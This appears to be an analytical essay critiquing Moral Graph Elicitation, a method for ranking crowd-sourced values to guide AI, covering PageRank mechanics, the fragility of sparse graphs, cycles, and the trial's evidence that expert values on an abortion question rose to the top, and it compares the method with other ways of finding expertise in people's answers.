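The argument fits the original design better than it fits the trial. In the original design, participants compared their own value with somebody else's, so Betty herself would judge whether Carla's value was wiser than hers. In the trial, that judgement came from whoever read the story about those two values, and Betty may not have been among them. The software picked stories close to each reader's own card, so many of the readers probably held a value like Betty's, but they were not the person Alice had supposedly endorsed. The comparison with referrals has the same problem. Employers who follow a referral and voters who delegate their vote under liquid democracy both turn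 to a person who can give an opinion, which a card cannot do.

A simpler defence is that if participants are right that B is wiser than A and that C is wiser than B, then C is presumably wiser than A, whoever made the judgements. This holds only if "wiser than" is transitive.

### How PageRank works

Larry Page, Sergey Brin and two colleagues described PageRank in *The PageRank Citation Ranking* (1998) as a way to rate web pages by the links between them, and compared it to someone surfing the web at random. In a moral graph, one can picture a reader who opens a random card and then usually follows an edge from it to a wiser card. She opens another random card if she gets bored, which happens now and then, or if no edge leads out of the card she is on. A card's score is the share of her time she spends on it in the long run.

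For a card v, the formula is

PR(v) = (1 − d)/N + d × [Σ PR(u)/L(u) + S/N]

where:

- PR(v) is the score of card v, and all the scores add up to 1.
- N is the number of cards.
- d is the damping factor, the chance that the reader follows an edge when she can. The usual value is 0.85.
- The sum Σ covers every card u that has an edge to v.
- L(u) is the number of edges that leave u, so a card with two outgoing edges passes half of what it gives along each.
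- S is the total score of the dead ends, which the formula shares equally among all the cards.

PageRank uses only the cards and the edges, so it ranks values rather than participants. The organisers' data also include who wrote each card and who voted on each edge, but PageRank doesn't use that information. It also has no data on who has been pregnant, who is a doctor or who has never thought about abortion before. A woman's experience can affect the result only if it improves what she writes on her card and other participants notice the improvement, or if it changes how she votes on the stories she reads.

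*The PageRank Citation Ranking* describes the method as measuring human interest and attention, and a link on the web is mostly a sign that somebody noticed a page. An edge in a moral graph is closer to what the organisers want, since participants had to judge that one value was wiser than another. But GPT-4 proposes the pairs, so a card that resembles many others will appear in more stories and have more chances to collect edges. Its score therefore partly reflects how often GPT-4 proposed it.

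### A worked example

Suppose there are five cards on the question of the Christian girl considering an abortion. Card A is about giving her accurate medical facts, B about reminding her what her church teaches, and C about setting out the arguments on both sides. Card D is about finding someone wise for her to talk to. Card E is about helping her say what she is afraid of, and then finding someone who can help with that fear. Participants judge D wiser than A, B and C, and E wiser than D. These judgements give four edges, three pointing to D and one to E.

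Nothing points to A, B or C, so they have the same score, b. With d at 0.85, D gets b plus 0.85b from each of A, B and C, or 3.55b. E gets b plus 0.85 of D's score, or about 4.02b. The five scores add up to about 10.57b and must total 1, so b is about 0.095. E therefore ranks above D, 0.38 to 0.34, even though E has one incoming edge and D has three.

The table shows this result and three variations. In the first, the edge from D to E is missing. In the second, the software has failed to merge E with F, a near-duplicate about helping her name her worries and then finding someone who can help with them. D has an edge to each. In the third, participants are so divided that the graph has edges in both directions between D and E.

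| Graph | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C point to D, and D points to E | 0.34 | 0.38 | – |
| The same without the edge from D to E | 0.47 | 0.13 | – |
| D points to both E and F | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| D and E point to each other | 0.48 | 0.43 | – |

The winner here depends on a single edge, the one from D to E. Without it, E falls from first place to a tie for last with A, B and C. With as few votes per edge as in the trial, one participant could change the result. If eight of 15 participants thought the move from D to E was a gain in wisdom, one change of mind would remove the majority, and D would win instead. Klingefjord and colleagues suggest training a model by taking the highest-ranked value for each context and rating replies by how well they follow it. Under that method, a lead of 0.38 to 0.34 would have the same effect as a much larger one.

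With the near-duplicate, D wins even though participants judged both E and F wiser, because E and F split the score that D passes on. The same thing happens in elections when two similar candidates split their supporters and a third wins. This is a particular problem for expert values, because a card may differ from E only in one line learned from experience. Merging the two cards would remove that line, but keeping them separate could split the score and let D beat both.

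Duplicates lower down have the opposite effect, raising the score of the card above them. A card with one inferior card below it scores 1.85b, while a card with three scores 3.55b. If those three express the same value in different words, the second card's score is nearly double what it would be if the software had merged them.

PageRank can rank a value above one that participants directly judged wiser, even when cards have been merged correctly. In the example, E stays ahead of D as long as no more than six cards point only to D. With seven, D moves ahead, despite the edge from D to E. This is defensible because it stops one weakly supported edge from outweighing a lot of other evidence. But it also means that the top-ranked value isn't always the one at the end of the chain, so an organiser who calls it the wisest should explain why. Edelman and colleagues write more generally of finding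 a group's wisest values "through graph algorithms", which would allow a different rule. One alternative would choose only among cards that no other card beats, which in the third row means E or F but never D.

### How many edges decide a winner

Real moral graphs are sparse enough for these effects to matter. The graph in the 2024 paper has 85 values and 100 edges, or about 1.2 incoming edges per value. The team also picks winners separately for each context, such as "when the user is in distress", so a winner may depend on only a handful of edges, as in the example.

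The October 2023 report kept 69 of its 71 candidate edges, 31 fewer than the paper has. The difference may come from later votes, a looser rule for keeping edges, or how the paper counts them. The paper defines an edge as a pair of cards plus a context, so it may count the same two values twice if participants compared them in two contexts.

The difference matters because connecting 85 cards into one network takes at least 84 edges. If the earlier graph also had 85 cards, its 69 edges would have left at least 16 separate groups, with no judgements linking one group to another. PageRank would still give every card a score. Scores within a group would reflect what participants said about those cards, but a comparison between the top cards of two groups would mostly reflect how many cards happened to be below each.

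Anyone can check how fragile the real ranking is, since the Meaning Alignment Institute published its data and code. Removing each of the 100 edges in turn and recalculating the ranking would show how often the winner in a context changes. If the winner rarely changes, the real ranking is less fragile than the worked example suggests.

### Direct votes

The main alternative is to count direct votes. The Meaning Alignment Institute considers this the most democratically legitimate option, and would count the cards that people wrote, those they selected as wise, and those they identified as more comprehensive than their own. A vote count is easy to understand, and nobody's vote moves to a value they haven't seen. But participants can vote only for values they happen to see.

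In the trial, the software chose those values partly by popularity. It first collected the 12 newest cards and the 12 "hottest", which were the ones that the largest share of viewers had selected. It then showed each participant the six of these closest to her own card. A card was therefore certain to be collected only until participants had produced 12 newer ones. After that, it had to be among the hottest.

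Early luck could decide whether a card continued to be shown. Participants selected about 38 per cent of the cards they saw, so an average card had roughly a 24 per cent chance that none of its first three viewers would select it. Its selection rate would then be zero, and participants could stop seeing it once it was no longer new. An equally good card that its first viewers happened to like would continue to be shown.

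Using shares rather than totals was sensible, since it kept a card from becoming hot merely because many people had seen it. But Klingefjord and colleagues compared PageRank with total direct votes. A card that 200 people see and 40 per cent select gets 80 votes, while a card that 20 people see and 60 per cent select gets 12, so the second card ranks far lower even though a larger share of its viewers selected it. This is a reason for caution about the team's finding that one value, "Informed Autonomy", rose under PageRank but slipped slightly under direct votes.

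A fairer comparison would show every participant a random selection of cards and rank the cards by the share of viewers who chose them. PageRank might still do better, because it uses more information. Random selection would also protect unusual cards, including those from people with rare experience, which are the most likely to stop being shown after a few viewers happen not to choose them.

### Whether "wiser than" carries through a chain

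If Ann is taller than Ben and Ben is taller than Cal, Ann must be taller than Cal. A relation that works this way is transitive. Klingefjord and colleagues assume that "wiser than" is transitive to some degree, and say that more research is needed. They think the assumption holds for at least one step, because most participants accepted their own value's position relative to one that others had judged wiser. But transitivity concerns two steps or more. Someone who wrote card A and accepts that B is wiser has confirmed only one step, and she might still reject C, which other people placed above B. Researchers could test this by showing her A and C without B and asking which is wiser.

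On the team's definition, a wiser value makes the less wise one unnecessary. This relation may not hold across a chain of comparisons, because something small could be lost at each step. Suppose one card is about giving the girl accurate medical facts and a second is about helping her understand her options. The second seems to make the first unnecessary, since she can't understand her options without the facts. A third card, about helping her discover what she really wants, might seem to make the second unnecessary, since options matter only in relation to what she wants. But a girl who has discovered what she wants still needs to know how many weeks pregnant she is, which the first card covers and the third does not.

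Another difficulty arises because different people disagree about different steps. Suppose that 100 people each have a consistent view of how wise three values are, and they divide like this:

- 20 people rank C above B and B above A.
- 40 people rank B above A and A above C.
- 40 people rank A above C and C above B.

If 60 of 100 participants think value B is wiser than value A, and 60 think C is wiser than B, a graph with those two edges ranks C highest. But 80 of the same participants could still think A is wiser than C. If the software never asks anyone to compare A with C, the organisers will present C as the wisest value even though most participants think it is less wise than A. This can't happen when nearly everyone agrees with both edges. If 95 people agree with each edge, at least 90 agree with both, and anyone consistent who agrees with both must also think C is wiser than A. Strong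 agreement on each edge therefore matters more in a long chain than in a single comparison, and bare majorities aren't a safe basis for a chain.

Chains also have to stay within a context. Comforting the girl may be wiser than informing her when she is in distress, and informing her may be wiser when she has a decision to make. Combined, these judgements would contradict each other even though nobody disagreed. But splitting the data into contexts leaves fewer edges in each, and a language model writes the phrases that define the contexts. "When the user is in distress" and "When advising someone in distress" look like one context, but the software can join their edges into a chain only if it matches the two phrases.

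### Cycles

A cycle occurs when the edges lead back to where they began, so that B is judged wiser than A, C wiser than B, and A wiser than C. In the example with 100 people, the organisers would find a cycle if they asked about the third pair. In the eighteenth century, the marquis de Condorcet described the same pattern in elections.

The Meaning Alignment Institute's design post instead predicts that cycles will be rare unless groups are fighting for their own interests, in which case the two groups' answers will create edges in opposite directions. The Institute recommends aggressively removing the related edges, erasing the related votes and leaving the dispute to some other method. Klingefjord and colleagues similarly suggest ordinary voting or separate models for different users. But the 100 people in the example are all sincere and nobody wants to defeat anyone, so a cycle doesn't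 show that a dispute is about power.

A good technical reason not to leave a cycle in the graph is that it would raise the scores of values because people couldn't agree about them. The imaginary reader keeps going round the cycle, so its cards collect a large score. In the last row of the worked example, D and E point to each other and have 91 per cent of the total between them, compared with 72 per cent when only D points to E.

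Removing every edge in a cycle seems wasteful when two of the edges have near-unanimous support and the third has a majority of one. The ranked pairs method, which the economist Nicolaus Tideman proposed for elections, accepts the strongest majorities first and skips any later one that would complete a cycle. A moral graph could use the same rule and lose only the weakest edge.

Klingefjord and colleagues found only one small cycle in the trial, ignored its edges, and describe the graph as coherent. The scarcity of cycles is weaker evidence of coherence than it seems, because 100 edges cover fewer than 3 per cent of the 3,570 possible pairs among 85 cards. A graph with 100 edges placed and directed at random among those cards would contain, on average, about one cycle of three or four cards. This comparison somewhat understates the trial's coherence, because a random graph would probably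 contain longer cycles too, and real edges cluster among similar cards, where short cycles form more easily. But GPT-4 also proposed the direction of each story. If it consistently favours some values over others, such as exploration over obedience, its stories will tend to point the same way, and readers who find them plausible will produce a graph with few cycles, whatever they would have said about the reverse stories.

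### Coordinated groups

The institute hopes that attempts at manipulation will also show up as cycles. This could work if two organised groups of similar size push in opposite directions. If only one group is organised, its edges will point where it wants them to. Suppose six of 15 ordinary participants think the character in a story became wiser, and nine don't. If four members of an organised group also say yes, the vote becomes ten to nine, which is enough for an edge under the paper's majority rule.

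Participants can't choose which stories they judge, which gives some protection against coordinated voting. But the stories are matched to their own cards, so a group that wants to vote on a particular value can describe something similar in the interview. Ten people who agree on their answers beforehand are quite likely to see the same stories.

Blocking an edge may be easier than creating one, because under the October 2023 rules a substantial minority could block an edge by voting for the opposite direction. If 14 of 15 participants support the edge from D to E, six newcomers who call the change a loss of wisdom bring the opposition to a third of the votes, which could be enough to remove it. In the worked example, D then wins easily without its supporters having to persuade anyone that D is wise. The majority rule is harder to sabotage this way but lets more weak edges through. Erasing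 votes whenever a cycle appears would similarly reward a group that creates one on purpose.

Owners of websites have long tried to raise their search rankings by setting up pages that link to one another. Members of a group could similarly submit several inferior versions of a value, each of which leads naturally to the version they want to win. The merging step guards against this as long as the language model identifies the versions as the same. The Meaning Alignment Institute argues that slogans and marketing campaigns are unlikely to get into the graph because the chatbot keeps asking people what they care about underneath. That seems plausible for people who have picked up a slogan, but someone who has planned her answers can invent a personal story. Klingefjord and colleagues leave the problem of sophisticated bad actors to later work.

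The organisers have the most power over the ranking. *Fairness-aware PageRank via Edge Reweighting* (2025) presents a method meant to make rankings fairer by changing the weights of edges so that chosen groups of items receive a target share of the total score. The paper warns that people could use such changes to amplify or suppress content deliberately, and recommends independent audits and clear records of the purpose of each change. An organiser could use a similar method to raise the scores of cards from women who have considered an abortion. This might improve the result, but the organiser would then be deciding whose values deserve extra weight, a decision that Moral Graph Elicitation was supposed to make unnecessary.

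### How far up the chain to go

The design post proposes a setting, h, for how far votes travel. It presents this as a compromise between wisdom and democratic legitimacy, but doesn't give a formula. In the simplest version, h would be the maximum number of edges a vote can travel, and a vote would count for every value it reaches.

Suppose that 100 people each choose one of the five cards in the worked example. A, B and C are chosen by 20 people each, D by 30 and E by 10.

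| Setting | Votes for D | Votes for E |
|---|---|---|
| h = 0 | 30 | 10 |
| h = 1 | 90 | 40 |
| h = 2 | 90 | 100 |

When h is 0, this is an ordinary vote and D wins. When h is 1, votes for A, B and C also count for D, and votes for D also count for E, so D wins by more. When h is 2, every vote counts for E. Without any limit, the card at the top of a single chain can never lose to a card beneath it, because it receives all of that card's votes, even if nobody chose it directly.

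PageRank has no such cut-off, but the damping factor works similarly. At a factor of 0.85, an endorsement keeps 85 per cent of its strength after one step, 72 per cent after two and 61 per cent after three. A lower factor makes distant endorsements count for less, and nothing about values makes 0.85 the right figure. In the worked example, E beats D only if the factor is above two thirds. At 0.5, D would win because it has more direct endorsements.

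The institute wants a setting that produces a model wiser than the one most users would have voted for, but whose behaviour still seems to them to come from their own contributions. It suggests that lower settings could reassure people who distrust the move away from "one person, one vote". A low setting also limits the damage if "wiser than" doesn't hold across long chains of values. But it makes an insight less likely to win if most people would reach it only through several intermediate values, and some of what experienced people know may be like this.

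Anyone who chooses h after seeing the graph can decide whether D or E wins, so the organisers should set h before the trial starts. They could also publish the winner for each setting of h. If the same value wins with h at 0, 1 and 2, nobody has to trust the chain to accept the result. If the winner changes, participants can see which value won on direct votes and which won once the chain was included.

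## What the abortion test showed

In August 2023, before the trial, the Meaning Alignment Institute wrote that it hoped participants would often judge minority opinions wiser than majority ones. It reasoned that people in a minority have insights into the situations that involve them, and it didn't mean only demographic minorities. Its examples included the doctor with the exceptional bedside manner and a counsellor, rabbi or pastor who might know best how to console a child in distress. It also suggested that people without health insurance or a bank account might hold values that take account of difficulties other people have never faced.

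The doctor and the rabbi have learned from helping many people, while the uninsured person has learned from living without insurance. In its only test of the idea, the trial counted people as experienced only if they had been in the situation themselves. A pastor who had counselled dozens of frightened girls wouldn't have counted unless she had also considered an abortion.

### How the test worked

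Klingefjord and colleagues carried out the test in four steps:

1. A language model read the interview transcripts and answered yes or no to one question: had the participant explicitly mentioned having had or considered an abortion?
2. It answered yes for 60 conversations, which had produced 20 distinct values.
3. The most common of these, "Informed Autonomy", came up in 22 per cent of the 60 conversations, or about 13.
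4. The team traced the position of "Informed Autonomy" as it counted more edges from more participants, ranking the values once by PageRank and once by direct votes.

The value rose to the top under PageRank but fell slightly under direct votes. The team offers this as evidence that a moral graph is scalable, meaning that more participants produce wiser values and reveal new expertise.

The result does show that a value can reach the top without anyone giving extra weight to the experienced people who hold it. The team also sensibly tracked the most common value, a choice that didn't depend on the final ranking. If it had instead picked whichever of the 20 values finished highest, that value's rise would have meant very little.

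The abstract says this happens "often", but the body of the paper is worded more cautiously. The chart's caption refers to "some evidence", and the team hopes the same effect will occur with other subjects.

The lower rank of "Informed Autonomy" under direct votes is also weak evidence against the institute's prediction that minority values would do well both when participants selected wise values from a list and when they compared values with one another. "Informed Autonomy" did well only in the comparisons. The way the software chose which cards to show may explain the lower rank, but if so, the vote count is a weak benchmark for PageRank.

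### Whether experience explains the value

The most serious gap in the test is that Klingefjord and colleagues don't report how common "Informed Autonomy" was among participants who hadn't mentioned an abortion. If 22 per cent of them held it too, the value is no more typical of experienced people than of anyone else, and its rise is not evidence about expertise. This seems a real possibility given the value's title, because most Americans who have signed a hospital consent form have met the idea that patients should get the facts and then decide for themselves.

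The sample is also small. "Informed Autonomy" came from 13 of the 60 conversations, and allowing for chance, its true share could plausibly be anywhere between 13 and 34 per cent. The other 47 conversations produced 19 other values, an average of between two and three conversations per value. "Informed Autonomy" was therefore clearly the most common value among experienced participants, but nearly four in five of them put forward something else.

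The paper defines an expert value as any value articulated by someone with the relevant experience, so all 20 values from experienced participants qualify. If a third of the trial's 85 values, or about 28, came from the abortion question, a random ranking would put one of these 20 first about 70 per cent of the time. The team chose a harder test by following a single value, which would have had only a 1 in 28 chance of ranking first at random.

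Because the software matched stories to participants' own cards, a value that many people held probably attracted more votes on its stories. An edge needs enough votes to enter the graph, so "Informed Autonomy" could have collected more edges than other values partly because it was popular, which is the effect PageRank was supposed to avoid.

The team could check this with the data it has. It would pick 60 people at random from everyone who answered the abortion question, find the most common value among them, and trace that value's position in the same way. By repeating this 1,000 times, it would learn how often a random group's most common value rises to the top. If this happened in 700 of the draws, the rise of the experienced group's most common value would be unremarkable, but if it happened in 30, experience would be a much better explanation.

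The curve's starting point is arbitrary, because every value has the same PageRank score before the team counts any edges, and the starting order depends on how the software breaks ties. Any value that ends near the top will then seem to have climbed, unless it happened to start there. The order in which participants arrived could also have affected the curve. The team could shuffle that order many times and report how early "Informed Autonomy" usually reaches the top. This would better test whether adding participants helps, because a single order might have been lucky.

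### Who judged the value wiser

The hope was that people without an experience would recognise the insight of people who had it. The test supports this only if the inexperienced participants did much of the judging, and the paper doesn't report their votes separately.

If the 500 participants divided equally among the three questions, about 167 answered the one about abortion, and the 60 experienced participants made up 36 per cent of them, a much larger share than the small minority in the institute's examples. A group that large can do much to raise its own values, especially when so few people vote on each edge. The roughly 13 participants who held "Informed Autonomy" were also among the most likely to see stories about it, so they could have supplied the majorities on some of its edges by themselves.

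This wouldn't involve any cheating, since people who hold a value can sincerely think it wiser than the alternatives. But if their votes explain its rise, the test shows that a large group can raise its own favourite, as it could in an ordinary election. Counting only the votes of participants who hadn't mentioned an abortion would settle the matter. If "Informed Autonomy" still came first, others would have recognised it as wiser, and the claim would be much stronger.

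### Who counted as experienced

Klingefjord and colleagues describe the experienced group in four ways. The differences matter when one applies the descriptions to particular people, such as the woman in the printed interview who had a pregnancy scare at college.

| Where in the paper | Who counts | The woman in the interview | A midwife who has never considered an abortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract | Women who have asked for advice about abortion | Apparently not | No |
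| Caption to the chart | Women who had considered having an abortion | Probably | No |
| Main text | Women familiar with the subject | Yes | Yes |
| Instruction for the search | Anyone who explicitly mentions having had or considered an abortion | Probably | No |

Only the search instruction affected the numbers. It didn't specify sex, so the 60 might have included a man who said that he and his girlfriend had considered an abortion. It also missed every woman who had faced the decision but chose not to tell a chatbot. The search would have counted these women as inexperienced, making the two groups look more alike than they are.

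The language model may also have counted participants who hadn't mentioned considering an abortion. Every interview about abortion opened with the girl's question, written in the first person, in which she says that she is considering one. When asked whether "the user" had mentioned considering an abortion, the model could occasionally have mistaken her words for the participant's. The number of matches, 60, is some reason to suspect this. If a third of the participants chose this question and half of those were women, about 83 women answered it, and 60 would be 72 per cent of them. The Guttmacher Institute, which studies reproductive health, estimates that about one in four American women has an abortion by the age of 45. More will have considered one, and women who had faced the decision were probably keener to answer the question, so 60 isn't impossible. A person could settle the matter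 by reading the 60 transcripts in a day or two, but Klingefjord and colleagues don't mention that anyone did.

The case of the woman in the interview also shows why it matters which values the team followed. She appears to meet the search criterion, and her card, "Religious Adherence", ended up below "Faith-anchored personal growth". The paper doesn't say whether she was among the 60. If she was, then other people judged another value wiser than at least one expert value. This doesn't count against the process, since 20 values can't all come first and "Faith-anchored personal growth" may also have come from an experienced woman. But it means that "expert values rise to the top" could be true even if most expert values sank. A reader would need the final positions of all 20 to know whether most of them did.

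All of this is consistent with the claim that the process works without a prior definition of experts, since the team needed a definition only to measure the result. But an analyst who defines experts afterwards has several reasonable options. She might count women who had abortions, women who considered one, or anyone close to the decision. She might then track their most common value, their highest-ranked value, or the average position of all their values. These options give nine possible tests, and one of them is quite likely to look encouraging by luck. There is no sign that Klingefjord and colleagues tried several and kept the best, but the paper doesn't rule it out, because they don't report having fixed the analysis beforehand.

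A test that looks only for a group the team has already named, as the abortion test did, also can't detect experts nobody had thought of. Klingefjord and colleagues object to choosing experts in advance partly because it prevents people from recognising new expertise. Yet women who have considered an abortion are among the first people an organiser would think of inviting. The process would be most useful if it found people nobody expected, such as older sisters who had once kept a secret like the girl's.

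### Designing a better test

Before collecting any data, the researchers would publish who counts as experienced, which values they will track and what result would count as failure. After the interviews and votes, every participant would fill in a short private questionnaire asking separately whether she had had an abortion, had considered one and continued the pregnancy, had helped a friend or relative through the decision, or had advised people about it at work. The answers would identify women who had not told the chatbot about their experience. They would also let the researchers compare people who had faced the decision with people who had advised on it at work, like the institute's doctor and rabbi. The questionnaire would come last because a question about abortion at the start might change what people say in the interview.

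The test should cover more than one subject. For the homework question, the obvious experienced group is parents who have raised a ten-year-old, though adults who refused to do homework as children may know something those parents don't. The question about the weapons used on January 6 has no obvious experienced group, and it would be useful to acknowledge in advance that some questions don't. New questions could test rarer experiences, such as the institute's own example of facing a hospital bill without insurance.

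The researchers would then compare experienced participants with others of similar age, sex, religion and politics. Otherwise, a value might seem to come from experience when it came from being younger or less religious. The groups would have to be larger than in 2023. If 22 per cent of experienced people and 10 per cent of similar people without that experience held a value, the researchers would need roughly 140 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

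They would calculate, for every value rather than one favourite, how much more common it is among experienced people than among the rest. A value put forward by 15 per cent of the experienced group and 3 per cent of the others would score 12 points, and a value equally common in both would score zero. If the process finds expertise, high-scoring values should tend to rank high even when only participants without the experience judge them. This method would also include the rare insights that the institute hoped to find. A single value held only by three experienced women proves little, but 30 such values that mostly finish near the top would be good evidence.

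Two comparisons would help the researchers interpret the result. In the first, they would keep every pair of values that participants compared, randomize the direction of each edge, and recalculate the ranking, repeating this 1,000 times. A value that ranks near the top in many of these shuffled graphs owes its position to how often the software offered it for comparison, not to what people thought of it. In the second, they would repeat the analysis with an experience that should be irrelevant, such as having broken an arm. If the values of people who have broken an arm also rise on the abortion question, something other than insight is raising them.

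Shuffling the edges can't detect a bias in the stories themselves. For that, the researchers would also need stories that run in both directions.

Finding expertise that nobody expected takes two rounds. In the first, the researchers would look for anything shared by the people who wrote the winning values. They would nearly always find something, because people have many things in common by coincidence. So they would write down their guess, for example that people who have kept a relative's secret give wiser answers to the girl, and recruit a new sample to check it in the second round. This would be slow, but it would test the feature that most distinguishes the process from inviting witnesses.

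Even a clear success would show only that people judge the values of experienced participants to be wiser. To test whether those values are good, the researchers could write some replies based on the top-ranked value and others based on the most popular one. Women facing the decision would each receive one kind of reply, without knowing which, and say some weeks later whether it had helped. Their answers would be subject to hindsight bias, but they wouldn't depend on anyone's opinion of a story.

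### Plans for a larger graph

In its October 2023 report, the Meaning Alignment Institute planned to follow the trial with a larger graph, with 100 cases instead of three and participants from around the world. It estimated that recruiting them and running the software would cost $50,000. It would then train a version of ChatGPT further on the graph, a step called fine-tuning, and test whether people preferred the result. By March 2024, Klingefjord and colleagues were fine-tuning a model on a new, larger graph. They expected to know soon whether users liked it, and said they would use larger graphs to confirm that the process improves with more participants.

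In *Wise AI*, a funding request on the website Manifund, Klingefjord described a four-to-six-month project that would produce an open model, a dataset and an academic paper. The request raised $5,550, including $5,000 from Lowe. Klingefjord thought the project was most likely to fail because a moral graph might have to be bigger than expected before it improved on existing methods. According to the closing note, other funders had covered the project. The note refers readers to the institute's newsletter but includes no result.

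The plan in that request also differs from the one in the report because the team would train the model on synthetic data, generated according to its theories of moral learning. Even if the model gave excellent advice and crowd workers confirmed this, that result wouldn't show that a crowd can identify its experienced members, because the data would come from a language model rather than from people who have been pregnant or gone without insurance.

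The newsletter shows that the Meaning Alignment Institute's interests have broadened. In December 2024 the institute wrote about the integrity of AI models, in June 2025 about a new economic mechanism, and in February 2026 about Anthropic's constitution for its chatbot Claude. In July 2025, the institute's *Introducing Full-Stack Alignment* announced a research programme with more than 30 researchers, who want to align both institutions and AI systems with what people value. The announcement does not mention the larger graph or the fine-tuned model.

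The paper behind that programme describes Moral Graph Elicitation at some length but leaves out the claim about expert values. Edelman and colleagues list as open questions whether such methods can capture the values of larger and more diverse populations, and whether values collected this way can reliably guide an AI system's behaviour in ways users would endorse. The omission may just reflect a lack of space, and it would be wrong to read it as a retraction.

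The proposed uses have since become more ambitious. Edelman and colleagues suggest that moral graphs might guide AI systems that act as democratic representatives, for example by negotiating over infrastructure that affects millions of people without polling them each time. In such a negotiation, it would matter a great deal whether the graph picks up the knowledge of the few hundred people who live beside the planned site, and the evidence that it can is still one value on one question. The team could modestly improve this evidence without new participants by searching the homework transcripts for people who say they have raised a child of about ten and checking where their values ranked.

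## Other ways to find expertise in people's answers

Moral Graph Elicitation is one of several methods that look for expertise without naming the experts first. Some of the others have better evidence behind them, mostly because their inventors could check the results against known answers. We can compare the methods by asking how each would treat the 20 people in a sample of 500 who have been in the position of the girl considering an abortion, if those 20 have learned something true that the other 480 haven't.

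### Cultural consensus theory

An anthropologist who arrives in a village may know neither the answers to her questions nor which villagers know them. *Culture as Consensus* (Romney, Weller and Batchelder, 1986) proposed a way to work out both from a single questionnaire. The method assumes that people who know a subject tend to give the same answers, while people who are guessing don't. Tennis players, for example, agree about tennis more often than people who have never played.

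Everyone answers the same questions independently. A person's competence, D, is the chance that she knows the answer to a question, and when she doesn't know, she guesses. On a yes-or-no question, two people who both know the answer always match. If at least one of them is guessing, they match half the time. Their match rate, M, is therefore

M = D₁D₂ + (1 − D₁D₂)/2

which rearranges to

D₁D₂ = 2M − 1

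A pair of people gives only the product of their two competences, but three people make three pairs, which is enough to find each person's competence without an answer key. Suppose Nora and Ivy match on 0.74 of the questions, Nora and Tess on 0.66, and Ivy and Tess on 0.62. The products are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Multiplying Nora's two products and dividing by the third gives 0.64, which is the square of her competence. Her competence is therefore 0.8, which makes Ivy's 0.6 and Tess's 0.4.

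The method then gives more weight to the answers of more competent people. Nora will be right 90 per cent of the time, since she knows 80 per cent of the answers and guesses half of the rest correctly. Ivy will be right 80 per cent of the time and Tess 70 per cent. If Nora answers yes and the other two answer no, Nora's answer alone gives odds of 9 to 1 for yes, and the other two answers together give odds of about 9.3 to 1 for no, so her answer almost cancels out theirs.

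Romney and colleagues tested this on 41 students at the University of California, Irvine, who answered 40 true-or-false general knowledge questions. The competences they calculated from matches alone correlated at 0.93 with the students' actual scores. The method recovered the right answer to every question except one, because most of the students believed that the star of *Spartacus* was called Burton, when it was Kirk Douglas. With only four of the students, two strong and two weak, it still got 37 of the 40 answers right.

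The *Spartacus* question shows what happens when most people share a mistake. Shared mistakes matter much more when the same people make them repeatedly. Suppose the 480 inexperienced participants answer a set of yes-or-no questions about what would help the girl, and any two of them match 82 per cent of the time. A woman who has been in the girl's position matches each of them on only 60 per cent of the questions, because on the rest she knows something that they don't. The formula gives each of them a competence of 0.8 and gives her 0.25. She would get the score of someone who mostly guesses even if she were right every time she disagreed with the others.

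In an equal vote, the 20 experienced women would have 4 per cent of the total weight. This method, which is meant to find knowledgeable people, would reduce their share to about 1 per cent, since it would take more than four of them to match the weight of one ordinary participant.

The same data can show that something is wrong, which offers a partial remedy. Two people with a competence of 0.25 should give the same answer only about 53 per cent of the time. If the experienced women agree with each other 90 per cent of the time, they must have something in common that the rest of the group lacks. Royce Anders and Batchelder published a version of the theory in 2012 that allows for more than one set of correct answers. An organiser could use it to find a group that nobody had thought of inviting. Somebody would still have to judge whether the group had an insight or only a shared belief, because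 members of a strict sect would also agree with one another and differ from everyone else.

Romney and colleagues' method assumes one correct set of answers for everybody, and they say that "preference" data need a different kind of model. They also describe a check that can show when the assumption fails. In Guatemala, 24 townspeople sorted 27 diseases into contagious and not contagious, and differences in competence explained most of the pattern in their answers. When 23 of them sorted the same diseases by whether they needed hot or cold remedies, no single pattern stood out, so the researchers concluded that the townspeople had no shared beliefs on that subject. Yes-or-no questions about the morality of abortion would presumably fail the check in the United States, and an organiser would then know not to use the method.

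Answers could pass the check without being wise. Weller, Romney and a colleague also used consensus to study which ways of disciplining children people considered appropriate, and found that how closely people shared the common view helped predict whether their families used corporal punishment. In a community where nearly everyone approves of beating children, the most "competent" person would be the one who knew best when the community considered a beating proper. An organiser who wants to know what would help the girl needs a different kind of knowledge from knowing what a community values.

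### The surprisingly popular answer

Most people say that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, because it is a large and famous city in the state. A minority know that the capital is Harrisburg. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) presents a method that can select the minority's answer in cases like this. Each person gives an answer and predicts how other people will answer, and the method selects whichever answer is more common than people predicted.

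People who think Philadelphia is the capital expect almost everyone to agree with them. People who know the capital is Harrisburg expect to be outnumbered, since they can see how others would make the mistake. So both groups predict a lot of "yes" votes. The actual number is lower than the average prediction, which makes "no" the surprisingly popular answer.

Prelec and colleagues explain why this works by comparing two possible worlds. Suppose 90 per cent of people would say yes if Philadelphia were the capital, and 60 per cent say yes because it isn't. People know roughly how common each answer would be in each world, but not which world they are in, so their predictions fall somewhere between 60 and 90 per cent. The true figure is 60 per cent, which is below nearly all the predictions. They prove that with ideal respondents the rule always selects the best answer given the available evidence.

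Asking people how confident they are doesn't achieve the same thing as asking them to predict how others will vote. Prelec and colleagues construct two questions with identical votes and confidence but opposite correct answers. Any rule that uses only votes and confidence must get one of them wrong, while predictions can be used to distinguish them.

They then tested the rule on 490 questions, including ones about state capitals, general knowledge, whether skin lesions were benign or malignant (judged by dermatologists), and the prices of modern artworks. Overall, it made 21.3 per cent fewer errors than majority voting. The reduction was 48 per cent for state capitals but only 14 per cent for general knowledge, where people mostly predicted that others would split fairly evenly, so their predictions gave the rule little information.

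The art questions are the closest to the problem of a knowledgeable minority. An average art professional had a 30 per cent chance of recognising that a $100,000 work was worth more than $30,000, but a majority did so only 10 per cent of the time. Everyone knew that expensive works are rare, so most of them cautiously guessed low, and voting counted this shared caution once for each voter. Under the new rule, a high price needed only about a quarter of the votes to win. PsyPost reports that Seung considers the method elitist, because it looks for people with expert knowledge, but also democratic, because it makes no assumption about who they are. Moral Graph Elicitation also aims to find expertise without assuming who has it.

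Prelec and colleagues suggest that the rule could also settle questions whose answers nobody can verify, such as disputes about history or artistic merit. But they tested it only on questions with known answers, and in the art studies they asked about price, not merit.

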